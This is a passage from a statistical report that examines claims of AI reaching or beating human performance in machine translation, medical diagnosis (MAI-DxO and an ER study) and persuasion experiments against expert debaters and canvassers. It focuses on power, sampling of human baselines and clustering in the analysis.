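Microsoft also ran the evaluation once on each of three fresh subsets of sentences. The human translation from scratch beat Combo-6 on all three, by 0.7, 2.1 and 1.4 points, but none of these differences was significant. Hassan and colleagues pooled the three rounds on the first subset for their main result but did not pool across subsets because they thought, reasonably, that this might upset the rescaling of the workers' scores. Pooling the three fresh subsets and treating every rating as independent, as the main analysis did, gives the human lead a p-value of roughly 0.03 to 0.04. Treating sentences rather than ratings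 as the independent units would weaken this result, so it is not strong evidence of a human advantage, but it shows that the verdict depended on which ratings were pooled.

### Chinese text that began as English

Only half of the 2,001 sentences in the full test set came from Chinese news. The rest came from English news that WMT's organisers had paid people to translate into Chinese, so that one test set could serve both translation directions. For those sentences, Microsoft's system was translating a human translation back into English.

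Translated text, or "translationese", tends to be simpler than original text. In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) found that original Chinese had a vocabulary about 13% more varied than translated Chinese in samples of equal length. Graham and colleagues found that nearly all the systems entered at WMT in 2017 and 2018 scored higher on text originally written in the target language. The average gain was 3.6 points for Chinese to English and 18 points for English to Latvian.

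When they split Microsoft's 181 sentences by original language, the near-tie turned out to be the average of two opposite results:

| Original language | Sentences | Human translation from scratch | Combo-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 92 | 67.1 | 64.3 |
| English | 89 | 70.0 | 73.8 |
| Both | 181 | 68.5 | 69.0 |

People who need Chinese news in English mostly need translations of text originally written in Chinese, so the first row is the relevant one, but it covers only 92 sentences. The proportions that Graham and colleagues report imply that the human version scored higher on 51 of them and Combo-6 on 41. A fair coin tossed 92 times would give a split at least that uneven about 35% of the time, so this comparison alone doesn't establish that the human translation was better.

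Toral and colleagues did a better analysis of the data Microsoft had released to support its claim of parity. They combined the ratings from all the evaluations and fitted a regression that allowed for differences between sentences and between raters, so that it did not treat repeated ratings as independent evidence. The human translation scored significantly higher on sentences originally written in Chinese, which is evidence against Microsoft's claim.

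### What the study could have detected

None of the earlier studies had reported a power calculation, so Graham and colleagues calculated the power of the rank-sum test. They measured the gap between two systems as the probability that a translation from the better system scores lower than one from the other. A value of 0.5 means the systems are equally good. On the 92 Chinese-origin sentences, the value was 0.435 for the human translation against Combo-5, a related system, and 0.446 against Combo-6.

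For a true value of 0.44, a study with 55 items has a power of about 0.19. Power rises to 0.34 with 110 items and 0.59 with 220, and passes 0.8 only at about 385. With 92 items it is about 0.29, so if the true gap was this size, roughly seven in ten such studies would have missed it, and each miss would have counted as parity under Microsoft's definition. Smaller gaps are much harder to detect. For a true value of 0.47, power is 0.08 with 55 items, and reaching 0.8 takes nearly 1,500 items.

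These figures are more useful for planning a study than for judging a finished one. The observed value of 0.435 is an estimate from 92 sentences, so the true gap could be much larger or close to zero. It also comes from comparing translations of the same sentence, whereas the rank-sum test compares scores across all sentences, so the match is only approximate.

*Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT* (Wei, Kocmi and Federmann, 2022) analysed 4,004 comparisons that Microsoft had run between translation systems over two years, with about 600 ratings per system. For Chinese to English, these comparisons reliably detected only differences of 2.6 points or more, while the median difference between systems was 1.5. Each of the three fresh subsets in the parity study also had about 600 ratings per system, and humans led by less than 2.6 points on all three. A study of that size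 would often find no significant difference even when a difference of one or two points existed.

### Professional translators look again

Two groups re-evaluated the Microsoft translations in 2018. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk suspected that judging isolated sentences hid the machine's mistakes (*Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, 2018). They used only articles originally written in Chinese and asked professional translators to choose between the human translation and Combo-6, with ties allowed. Four translators judged how well each version conveyed the Chinese, and four others judged only which was better English. The translators judged both single sentences and whole articles.

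Translators who compared the versions with the Chinese chose the human one in 86 of 189 untied ratings of single sentences, which is not a significant difference. On whole articles they chose it in 104 of 178, a significant preference. Those who judged only the English preferred the human version in both settings, and by 99 to 44 on whole articles. Judging sentence by sentence can miss inconsistencies across an article. In an article about an app, the human translator always rendered its name as "WeChat Move the Car", but Combo-6, which translated each sentence separately, called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". Each name might seem acceptable in isolation, but a reader of the whole article would be confused.

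This study also counted each rating as a separate item. The researchers had scrambled five of its 55 articles to catch careless raters, so the 178 ratings covered only 50 articles, with up to four ratings each. Agreement between the translators was low, from 0.13 to 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This casts some doubt on their judgements, but it also makes ratings of the same article closer to independent. If we use the agreement figures as rough correlations between those ratings, the p-value for the 104-to-74 result rises from 0.03 to between 0.05 and 0.1. The preference for the human version's English remains clearly significant after the correction.

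Graham and colleagues object that 55 documents give very little power. Their objection is valid when planning a study, but weaker against a study that did find a difference. The more likely problem is that the study overstated the difference, since small studies reach significance mainly when chance has enlarged it.

Toral and colleagues had five evaluators rank the human translation and the outputs of Microsoft's and Google's systems, with the neighbouring sentences visible. The evaluators, two professional translators and three bilingual researchers in language technology, made 6,675 pairwise judgements on 503 sentences from 49 documents. The human translation scored significantly higher on text originally written in Chinese. On text originally written in English, Microsoft's system scored higher, but not significantly. The professionals agreed with each other more than the researchers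 did, and saw a wider gap between the human and machine translation. In the researchers' judgements alone, that gap was not significant.

It seems plausible that professionals notice mistakes that other bilinguals overlook, but two professionals are too few to establish this. The study also relied on TrueSkill, which turns pairwise comparisons into ratings. WMT had used TrueSkill to rank systems from as few judgements as possible, so its groupings are not equivalent to ordinary significance tests. All the text originally written in English came from only eight long documents.

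Toral and colleagues also found grammatical errors and mistranslations in the human translation, and suspected that an inexperienced translator had produced it or had corrected machine output. If so, the original study compared its system with a rather weak human baseline. The machine still did worse than that baseline on texts originally written in Chinese.

### The 2019 re-run

Graham and colleagues then repeated the evaluation with a planned sample size. They used only text originally written in Chinese and aimed for more than 385 distinct sentences per system. Crowd workers rated the sentences by direct assessment, as in the original study, but saw them in order within their documents. The 131 workers gave 13,214 ratings, about half of which came from workers who passed the quality checks.

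With roughly 900 sentences per system, the human translation averaged 80.3 points, significantly more than both the corrected Google output (76.6) and Combo-6 (76.5). The workers also rated whole documents, a little over 100 per system. The order was the same, at 78.9, 77.5 and 76.0, but no difference was significant. Microsoft's definition would therefore imply parity based on the document ratings but not the sentence ratings, although the translations and the pool of workers were the same. Graham and colleagues included the document ratings to demonstrate this problem.

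Their own analysis has some of the same faults. They used the rank-sum test again, although the systems had translated the same text. They also treated 900 sentences as independent, although they came from just over 100 documents. A clustered standard error would have been larger, though pairing would probably have recovered some of the precision. They called the tie between Combo-6 and the corrected Google output "legitimate" because the sample was large. But according to their power table, 900 sentences give a power of only about 0.6 for a value of 0.47, so the tie does not establish parity either.

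Despite these flaws, all three re-evaluations favoured the human translation on Chinese originals, even though they used different raters and methods. The 2018 claim was therefore almost certainly wrong for that kind of text. But the re-evaluations all reused the translation that Microsoft had bought from one vendor, so they could not show how much translators differ.

### Where the comparison stands in 2025 and 2026

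Machine translation has since improved greatly. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, compared 60 systems under conditions that addressed most of the criticisms above. Every source text was an original, the systems received whole documents, and professional annotators marked the errors. The human reference translations reached the top group of entries in only six of 15 language pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the other models in 14 of the 15.

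The nine pairs in which human translations fell outside the winning cluster are much better evidence than the 2018 result, because they rest on differences the evaluation found rather than on a failure to find any. The organisers had also made the task harder for machines. For news, speech and social media, they selected the most difficult texts using a model that predicts translation quality. For speech translated from Czech, the human translators worked from corrected transcripts, while the systems received the recordings and automatic transcripts with errors. Luck is unlikely to explain nine pairs out of 15, although with 60 systems in the contest, one might beat the human translation in some language pair by chance.

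The six pairs in which the human translation stayed in the winning cluster are harder to interpret, because the human version may have been the best entry or the evaluation may have been too small to separate it from the leading systems. The English source texts contained 384 segments of about 100 words or more, almost exactly the number at which power passes 0.8 in the 2019 table for a value of 0.44. Those segments came from 113 documents, but all the English literary text came from two chapters of one amateur story. A system that suited that author's style would have had an advantage on all 85 literary segments.

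The 2026 evaluation described in *In the Blind* (2026) was larger, with 23 campaigns in which annotators assessed 48 systems and marked 561,481 errors. Its analysis also avoids the mistake of 2018 by first averaging the scores wherever annotators had assessed the same translation of a segment more than once. *REBEAL* (2026) ranks the human references against the systems in a series of WMT campaigns and concludes that the references are no longer the best translations.

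WMT's 2026 contest included two human entries, one translated from scratch and one made by correcting machine output. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) scored both with a language model judge. The corrected version ranked first on average and the version from scratch ranked near the middle, the reverse of their order in the 2019 re-run. People may now produce their best work by correcting a machine draft, or the judge may give higher scores to translations that stay close to the structure of the source. Only human ratings can distinguish between these explanations. Two human entries are also too few to show how much translators vary.

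## Medical diagnosis: few doctors standing for all doctors

In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a paper in the journal Science about MAI-DxO, an AI system for diagnosing patients. It was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). A Korean press report, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), gives the system's accuracy as 83% on 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, compared with 36% for doctors with textbooks and internet search and 22% for doctors without them. On cases from US emergency admissions, it gives 80% for the system and 47% for doctors.

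A translation study with hundreds of sentences can look large even if it has only one or two human translations. Medical studies have a similar weakness, because they may include hundreds of cases but rely on a small group of doctors to represent the whole profession.

### Twenty-one doctors and 56 cases

Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) describe an earlier round of the comparison in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, the preprint that preceded the Science paper. They turned 304 consecutive NEJM case reports, published between 2017 and 2025, into simulated consultations. The doctor or AI system starts with a summary of two or three sentences, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to a diagnosis. A language model with access to the full report answers the requests and makes up realistic results for tests that the report doesn't mention. Another language model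 grades the diagnosis from 1 to 5, and 4 or more counts as correct. In MAI-DxO, one language model plays a panel of five doctors who debate what to do next.

Nori and colleagues recruited 21 physicians practising in the US or UK, with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. The researchers chose generalists because the cases covered many areas of medicine. The doctors worked on the 56 most recent cases, in random order, and completed as many as they could. They could not use search engines, language models or other online sources, because the original cases are online and a search might have turned up the answer.

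The doctors completed 36 cases each on average, for a total of 764 diagnoses. Their average accuracy was 19.9%, and the best doctor scored 41%. MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 47 of the same 56 cases, or 83.9%.

The preprint's headline comparison is less careful, since it compares AI scores on all 304 cases with the doctors' scores on 56. This did not favour the AI systems, which tended to do better on the 56. MAI-DxO could also send several requests together, while the doctors made theirs one at a time, but it scored 83.9% whether or not it did so. Errors by the automatic grader can't explain much of the gap either. When physicians regraded 56 of MAI-DxO's diagnoses and 56 of the doctors', they disagreed with the grader on only five, and thought it had been too strict on four of those.

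Nori and colleagues used a paired test to check whether MAI-DxO improved on the models it was built from. Their text reports no test comparing MAI-DxO with doctors, and no confidence interval for either.

### Doctors and cases are both samples

An interval for that comparison has to allow for a different choice of cases and a different choice of doctors. Take the model's score on case $i$ (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and subtract doctor $j$'s score on the same case. The result can be split into four parts:

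$$x_{ij} = \mu + c_i + d_j + e_{ij}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the model's true lead over the average doctor on the average case. That lead shifts up or down by $c_i$ on case $i$ and by $d_j$ against doctor $j$. The interaction term, $e_{ij}$, covers a particular doctor's luck or special knowledge on a particular case, such as having treated the same rare disease the year before.

If $D$ doctors each diagnose the same $C$ cases, the variance of the average lead is

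$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{lead}) = \frac{\sigma_c^2}{C} + \frac{\sigma_d^2}{D} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{CD}.$$

Adding cases reduces the first and last terms but not the middle one. If doctors' skill has a standard deviation of 8 percentage points and the study has five doctors, the middle term contributes a standard error of $8/\sqrt{5}$, or about 3.6 points, however many cases the researchers add. Such a study could not have 80% power to detect a lead much smaller than 10 points.

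In practice the uncertainty is greater, because the researchers would have to estimate the 8 points from the same five doctors. To allow for this, statisticians replace the usual multiplier of 1.96 with 2.78 for five doctors. Even with unlimited cases, the 95% interval would extend about 10 points either side of the estimate instead of 7.

The 200-question example from the start of the report shows how the terms combine. There, the difference between the model and one person varied from question to question with a standard deviation of about 48 points. If half of that variance comes from the cases and half from the interaction, and doctors' skill again has a standard deviation of 8 points, the standard errors of the lead are as follows:

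| Doctors | 50 cases | 200 cases | 1,000 cases | Unlimited cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5 | 8.7 | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 6.4 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 5.3 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 1.8 |

The paired standard error in that example was 3.4 points, so the model's 8-point lead over one person was significant. If that person is used to represent a whole profession, the standard error rises to 8.7 points and the 95% confidence interval for the lead runs from −9 to 25 points.

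Not every doctor has to see every case. Researchers who can collect 1,000 diagnoses might have five doctors diagnose 200 cases each (a standard error of 4.5 points) or 20 doctors diagnose the same 50 cases (5.3 points). A better plan is to spread 200 cases over 20 doctors, so that each doctor sees 50 cases and each case goes to five doctors. The last term of the formula is then divided by 1,000, the number of diagnoses, and the standard error falls to 3.2 points. This plan covers a quarter of the possible doctor-case pairs. Microsoft's study covered about two thirds, so it was closer to having every doctor see every case. The same reasoning applies to any study that collects many observations from each of a few people, as some persuasion experiments do.

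### From words to X-rays

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did. An experiment might time people as they read 20 nouns and 20 verbs, to find out which kind of word people read faster. Analysts routinely allowed for the possibility that other people might have given different results, but they treated the 40 words as the whole language. In *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973), the psychologist Herbert Clark argued that results analysed this way might hold only for the words the experimenter happened to pick.

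Clark proposed analysing such an experiment twice. The first analysis averages over words and asks whether the effect is large compared with its variation between people. The second averages over people and asks whether it is large compared with its variation between words. Each yields an F ratio, which is roughly the squared effect divided by its error variance, and Clark combined the two:

$$\frac{1}{\min F'} = \frac{1}{F_1} + \frac{1}{F_2}.$$

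This amounts to adding the two error variances. If $F_1$ is 8 and $F_2$ is 6, both results are significant, because the threshold is usually a little above 4. But the combined value is only 3.4, so there is no good evidence that the effect would hold for new people reading new words.

In comparisons between AI and doctors, the error bars tend to account for the choice of cases but not the choice of doctors. The psychologists Clark criticized made the opposite mistake by accounting for the choice of people but not the choice of words.

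Radiology has standard methods for accounting for variation among both doctors and scans. In a multi-reader, multi-case study, several radiologists ("readers") interpret the same set of scans, usually with and without a new technology. Readers rate how confident they are that each scan shows disease, and a reader's accuracy is the probability that they rate a diseased scan higher than a healthy one. Dorfman, Berbaum and Metz's *Receiver Operating Characteristic Rating Analysis* (1992) described a way to analyse these studies. The analyst leaves out one scan at a time and recalculates each reader's accuracy to see how much that scan contributes. An analysis of variance then treats both the readers and the scans as random samples.

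When a radiology study tests a new technology by having the same readers work with and without it, skilled readers score higher both ways, so subtracting one score from the other cancels most of the variation in skill. The remaining variation between readers comes from the technology helping some more than others. A study that compares doctors with a model working on its own has no such pair of scores for each doctor, so the variation in their skill doesn't cancel. It therefore needs more doctors than the radiology study to reach the same precision.

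### How secure is the lead?

The preprint's results allow a rough estimate of how much the 21 doctors differed in skill. The best of 21 people typically scores about 1.9 standard deviations above the average. The best doctor scored 21 points above it, which suggests a standard deviation of about 11 points. If all the doctors had been equally good, luck over 36 cases would have produced a standard deviation of about 6.7 points. Subtracting the variance due to luck from the total variance leaves a standard deviation of about 9 points for real differences in skill. This estimate rests on one doctor's score and could be well off, but it is close to the 8 points assumed above.

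If the 764 diagnoses were independent, the doctors' 19.9% would have a standard error of 1.4 points and an interval from 17% to 23%. Given a standard deviation of 9 points between doctors, and assuming one of 20 points between cases, the standard error is about 3.5 points and the interval runs from 13% to 27%. The 764 diagnoses carry about as much information as 130 independent ones. MAI-DxO's interval on the 56 cases is wider, at roughly 72% to 91%.

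None of this overturns the result. Even if the system's success on a case were unrelated to the doctors' success on it, the interval for the 64-point lead would run from about 52 to 76.

The lead in the later comparison, in which the doctors could look things up, would also be significant under harsh assumptions. Suppose the doctors' 36% had come from only five doctors and 50 cases, and that their skill had a standard deviation of 15 points. Suppose also that the doctors all tended to solve the same cases, and that these were unrelated to the ones MAI-DxO solved, which makes the case term about as large as it could reasonably be. The standard error would be 11 points, and with the multiplier for five people, the interval for the lead would run from 17 to 77 points. Under the same assumptions, the interval for the 33-point lead on emergency cases would run from 2 to 64 points. Even this smaller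 lead would be significant, although such a study would estimate its size very imprecisely.

The system also seems to be better than nearly all generalists on these cases, not just the average one. If doctors' scores have a mean of 36% and a standard deviation of 9 points, the system's 83% is about five standard deviations above the mean. If the standard deviation is 15 points, it is still about three above.

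Closer comparisons in the same preprint are less certain. Nori and colleagues write that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model with an accuracy of 49.3%, outperformed even the best doctor, who scored 41%. If that doctor saw 36 cases, the interval for the 8-point difference runs from about −9 to 25 points. But the 41% probably overstates the doctor's true accuracy, because the top scorer among 21 people has usually been lucky as well as good. On the estimates above, the true figure was more likely about a third, so the claim about GPT-4o is probably right, although the two scores alone don't establish it.

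It is also unclear how much of the lead comes from Microsoft's panel of simulated doctors. In the preprint, OpenAI's o3 model scored 78.6% alone and 81.9% as part of the standard MAI-DxO, a difference that was not statistically significant. A version that ran several panels and combined their answers scored 85.5%, significantly better than o3 alone. Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, reports that much of the improvement in the Science study also came from stronger underlying models, with the best results from GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lead over generalists therefore seems to come from recent models in general.

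### Two doctors in a Boston emergency room

A separate paper in Science, by Brodeur and colleagues, had far fewer doctors. It compared OpenAI's o1 model with two attending emergency physicians on 76 cases from a Boston hospital (Whatcott, 2026, *The AI-Beats-Doctors Study Didn't Measure ER Medicine*). NPR's headline was "An AI model beat ER doctors at diagnosing patients."

With 76 cases, the researchers could learn a fair amount about how o1 compares with those two physicians, but the headline is about emergency doctors in general, and the study sampled only two. If doctors' skill were known to have a standard deviation of 8 points, sampling only two doctors would by itself contribute a standard error of 5.7 points. If the standard deviation had to be estimated from the two physicians themselves, and their scores were 11 points apart, the 95% interval would extend about 70 points either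 side of the estimate, because the t multiplier for two people is 12.7. Emergency doctors are very unlikely to vary that much, but the evidence for this has to come from other studies.

Adding cases would have done almost nothing to improve the estimate of how emergency doctors perform. Having ten physicians each diagnose 15 or 16 of the 76 cases would have given a much better estimate from about the same number of diagnoses.

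### What more doctors would not settle

The strongest objections to the MAI-DxO comparison concern the choice of doctors rather than their number. All of them were generalists working alone, but hospitals normally give cases this hard to specialists or teams, and Сизов points out that neither took part. Adding a thousand generalists would make the estimate of generalists' performance more precise, but that would still be the wrong baseline for a hospital that has specialists to call on.

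If four doctors each have a 36% chance of finding the right diagnosis, and their successes are independent, at least one of them will find it in $1 - 0.64^4$, or 83%, of cases, which is also MAI-DxO's score. A real team would do worse, because doctors tend to miss the same cases and because the team would still have to recognise which member was right. But its members could be specialists in different fields, which would raise their chances and make their mistakes less alike. Nori and colleagues ask whether individual doctors or whole hospital teams are the right comparison, and argue that no single doctor could be expected to master such a range of cases. That is a good explanation of the gap between MAI-DxO and the doctors, and also a reason not to judge hospital care by it.

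The rules also affect the baseline. Doctors with textbooks and internet search scored 14 points higher than doctors without them, which is about four times the standard error from sampling only five doctors. Banning these resources understates what doctors can do, because at work they can look things up and ask colleagues, but allowing search would overstate it if they found the published case. Effort may matter too. The preprint's doctors had no time limit, but the researchers had asked them to complete as many cases as possible, and they spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. Doctors would presumably spend longer on a real patient with a mysterious illness.

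The cases also came from NEJM, which publishes them because they are difficult and instructive. As Nori and colleagues acknowledge, none of the patients was healthy or had a harmless condition, so the researchers could not measure false positives, meaning diagnoses of disease in people who don't have it. A doctor who suspects rare tumours too readily would do well on this test but order many unnecessary biopsies in a clinic. Ordinary doctors learn to suspect common conditions first, because most of their patients have them, and this lowers their scores on the test. Radiology studies avoid this problem by including healthy scans.

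The emergency cases are closer to ordinary practice, and the system's lead on them is 14 points smaller. It might shrink further among patients who visit a family doctor, although two sets of cases are too few to establish a trend. *SDBench*, the benchmark's web page by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, describes its second dataset as drawn from hospital records and similar to discharge summaries. Hospital staff write discharge summaries after the patient's stay, when they usually know the diagnosis, so the records may leave out many findings that turned out not to matter but that a doctor meeting the patient for the first time would have had to sort through.

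The models may also have memorised some of the cases. In 2025 the researchers kept the 56 newest cases hidden from the people developing the system, and most of those cases had appeared after the models' training data ended. The system did about as well on them as on the older ones, which is good evidence that it was not relying on memorised answers. This check becomes weaker with every new model, since a model trained in 2026 could have seen any case published in 2025, so later models need to be tested on newer cases.

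Diagnosing a written case correctly is also different from helping a patient. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes. 박 reports that Microsoft and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston have begun a study of real patients in the emergency department and elsewhere in the hospital.

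### Should a doctor check the machine?

These distinctions matter for a dispute about whether doctors should supervise diagnostic AI. The trade magazine Medical Economics reports an argument that once AI alone is reliably better than doctors alone at a task, adding a doctor tends to make the results worse. Its proponents cite a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI, at least 20 of them in medicine. Combining the two improved on people alone where people had outperformed the AI, but did worse than the AI alone where the AI had outperformed people.

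The second finding is probably somewhat exaggerated. If analysts sort experiments by which side scored higher, the group in which the AI won will include some where it scored too high by luck, which makes any combination of people and AI look worse by comparison. Experiments with few participants and few cases are the most prone to this. The bias can't explain the whole pattern, because it also makes the combination look worse in experiments that people won, and the combination still came out ahead in those.

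The same proponents cite a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform AI alone. Medical Economics calls this a similar conclusion, but it is weaker because small studies can easily miss a modest benefit.

The argument also depends on the claim that the system is "reliably better", which the MAI-DxO results support only in comparison with generalists working alone on difficult written cases. A hospital deciding whether a specialist should review the system's diagnoses needs to know how the system compares with that specialist on the hospital's own patients.

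## Persuasion: a large study with few expert persuaders

A persuasion experiment can have thousands of participants but few human experts, because one debater or fundraiser can hold dozens of conversations. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reports four experiments in which AI systems and people tried to change participants' minds. The experiments cover 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants, but only 56 elite debaters and 19 professional canvassers. The researchers, several of them from the UK government's AI Security Institute, concluded that AI systems out-persuade human experts in conversation.

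### Four experiments

In every experiment, a web application randomly assigned each participant on arrival to a text conversation with an AI system, with a human persuader or, as a control, with ChatGPT about a non-political topic. Nobody told the participants whether their partner was human. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten statements about British policy, such as that the UK should keep the monarchy, from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. In the fourth, they could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children.

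The tournament winners in the first experiment were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 online workers who had competed at the same task. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. Forty-three of them returned for the second experiment after coaching. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm.

| Experiment | Human persuaders | Conversations | AI's lead (95% interval) |
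|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 random laypeople | 1,108 | 8.2 points (6.7 to 9.7) |
| 1 | 87 tournament winners | 993 | 5.6 points (4.1 to 7.1) |
| 1 | 56 elite debaters | 1,030 | 4.6 points (3.1 to 6.1) |
| 2 | 43 coached debaters | 1,081 | 4.1 points (2.5 to 5.7) |
| 3 | 19 canvassers | 975 | 5.9 points (4.3 to 7.5) |
| 4 | 18 canvassers | 1,020 | 10.8 pence (6.4 to 15.1) |

The researchers aimed for about 1,000 conversations per human group because they could afford that many, not because of a power calculation. The intervals imply a minimum detectable difference of about 2 points on the attitude scale, so the attitude experiments were large enough to find leads of this size. The researchers didn't correct these results for multiple comparisons, but each of the six leads is nearly five standard errors or more from zero and would survive a Bonferroni correction for thousands of tests.

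A paired design was impossible because a participant who had already heard the case for the monarchy would not start from the same point the second time. Random assignment instead makes the groups comparable on average, and adjusting for each participant's initial rating removes some of the variation that pairing would have removed.

For the attitude experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used a mixed-effects model, which treats some sources of variation as random samples and others as fixed. They treated persuaders as a random sample, so the intervals account for differences in persuaders' ability. They did the same for participants, who could take part up to five times on different topics. They treated the ten policy statements as fixed, so strictly the intervals apply only to those ten. The donation experiment had one charity and one conversation per participant, and its model again treated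 persuaders as a random sample.

### What 1,000 conversations are worth

Conversations with one persuader belong together in the same way as questions about one passage. Suppose $J$ persuaders hold $m$ conversations each. Let $\tau^2$ be the variance between persuaders, $\sigma^2$ the variance between conversations with the same persuader, and $\rho = \tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$ the similarity of results from one persuader. The variance of the group's average is then

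$$\frac{\tau^2}{J} + \frac{\sigma^2}{Jm} = \frac{\tau^2+\sigma^2}{Jm}\,\big[1 + (m-1)\rho\big].$$

The term in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance. With 20 persuaders, 50 conversations each and a $\rho$ of 0.05, it is 1 + 49 × 0.05, or 3.45. The 1,000 conversations therefore give as much information as 1,000/3.45, or about 290, independent ones. Adding 50 conversations per persuader would raise this effective sample size to only about 336, and with 20 persuaders it can't exceed 400 however many conversations each one has. Recruiting 20 more persuaders, with 50 conversations each, would raise it to about 580.

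Medical researchers have the same problem when a few therapists treat many patients. *Randomised controlled trial of a psychotherapeutic intervention to improve quality of life*, the plan for a trial with 21 therapists, also assumes a $\rho$ of 0.05. *Assessing potential sources of clustering in individually randomised trials* (Kahan and Morris, 2013) shows that the analysis has to account for therapists when patients of the same therapist have similar results and each therapist works mainly in one arm of the trial. Human persuaders meet the second condition because all their conversations are on the human side. In some simulations, ignoring such clustering pushed the Type I error rate above 20%. In the example comparing 20 persuaders with 1,000 independent AI conversations, the rate would be about 19% instead of 5%.

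Clustering is often mild. In *Recommendations for the analysis of individually randomised controlled trials with clustering*, Flight, Allison and colleagues (2016) found a $\rho$ below 0.05 in all four trials they re-analysed, and ignoring clustering made little difference. But they warn that even a low $\rho$ can matter when each practitioner sees many people, and the canvassers had more than 50 conversations each.

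In the persuasion experiments, $\rho$ seems to have been tiny. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the standard deviation between persuaders in the same group was only about 0.7 points. The published intervals suggest that individual conversations varied by 15 to 25 points, which makes $\rho$ about 0.002 at most. If the canvassers varied as little as the other groups, their 975 conversations gave as much information as nearly 900 independent ones.

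The main conclusion would hold even if clustering were much stronger. If $\rho$ were 0.05 and conversations had a standard deviation of 25 points, persuaders would differ with a standard deviation of 5.6 points, eight times the estimate. Adding that to the reported uncertainty, and using the larger multiplier needed for 19 people, gives an interval of 2.7 to 9.1 points for AI's lead over the canvassers in attitude change. The same calculation gives 3.5 to 18.1 pence for donations, even with the largest variation possible for donations between nothing and £1. The lead in attitude change would lose significance only if the standard deviation of the canvassers' skill reached about 12 points.

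The claim that no individual human matched the AI is less secure. The researchers estimated 318 individual effects in the first two experiments, counting coached debaters twice, and none exceeded the AI's average. They estimated that a new persuader from any group would have less than a 0.1% chance of exceeding it. But each individual estimate is based on about 13 conversations and has a standard error of 4 to 7 points, so the data could hardly rule out a true spread of 2 points between persuaders. With that spread, about 2% of coached debaters would be better than the AI.

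The tournament winners' results are also some evidence that skill varies more than a standard deviation of 0.7 points would imply. The winners beat the random laypeople by 2.5 points, but with that standard deviation, perfect selection of the top tenth would raise the average by only about 1.2. The winners' practice and higher pay may explain the rest of the gap.

A smaller study is much more sensitive to clustering. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested the language model Llama 3.1 against 20 experienced debaters in 100 debates, each judged by five people. The model won 51.2% of the 500 judgements. Treating them as independent would give an interval from 47% to 56%, but if judges of the same debate nearly always agreed, the interval would run from 41% to 61%. The study shows that the model was competitive, but it could have been clearly better or clearly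 worse than these debaters.

### A fair chance for the humans

A model can beat a human baseline because the people were poorly paid or unprepared. Random laypeople in the first experiment earned £12 an hour, with a £10 bonus for the top tenth. If the study had stopped after that experiment, AI's lead would have looked nearly twice as large as it did against the debaters.

The debaters had far better conditions than the doctors who were compared with MAI-DxO, which addresses some of the objections to that comparison. They had three weeks' notice, about eight hours of paid research and some live practice, and they voted on which policy statements they could argue most persuasively. The best performer won £1,000, and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, based on their effect relative to the AI's.

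For the second experiment, the debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how much each earlier conversation had changed the participant's mind, and read what the AI would have said instead. They then moved attitudes by 1.0 point more than before, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5. Given that interval, coaching may still be useful, but this coaching was unlikely to close a gap of four points or more.

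The canvassers had less preparation but more experience of persuading strangers, with a median of about 10,000 conversations over their careers. In the donation experiment, they raised money for a charity that their team had already collected £824,297 for. But they probably did much of that work in person, and typing may not have suited them.

Repeating the comparison with new experts supported the claim more than adding conversations with the same debaters could have. If AI's lead had depended on some weakness of competitive debaters, such as arguing to impress judges, it should have shrunk against canvassers, who persuade strangers for a living. The repetitions were not fully independent, because the same team ran them all on the same platform and the canvassers all came from one firm. Treating the canvassers as a random sample accounts for differences between canvassers within that firm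 but not for differences between firms.

The researchers also preregistered all four experiments, recording their planned analyses before collecting data. This makes it harder to try several outcomes and report only the one that favours AI. In the first two experiments, participants with human partners dropped out somewhat more often, but AI's lead remained above zero when the researchers recalculated it under the least favourable assumptions about who had left.

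The donation result shows that AI's advantage extended beyond survey answers. The headline claim that AI was "nearly 3x more effective" is much less certain than its lead of 10.8 pence. Relative to the control conversation, AI raised 17.2 pence more per participant and the canvassers raised 6.4 pence more, but the interval for the canvassers' figure runs from 0 to 12.8 pence. If the true figure were 12.8 pence, a lead of 10.8 pence would make AI less than twice as effective.

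### A tie at human speed

The AI systems wrote an average of 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. In the second experiment, the researchers therefore had some participants talk to an AI restricted to about 51 words per message and slowed to about 92 seconds per reply. Its effect differed from that of the coached debaters by 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

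This is much better evidence of parity than Microsoft's translation study provided, because the interval is narrow. It would support a parity claim with a margin of 2 points, which is about half of AI's usual lead over the same debaters, but not with a margin of 1 point.

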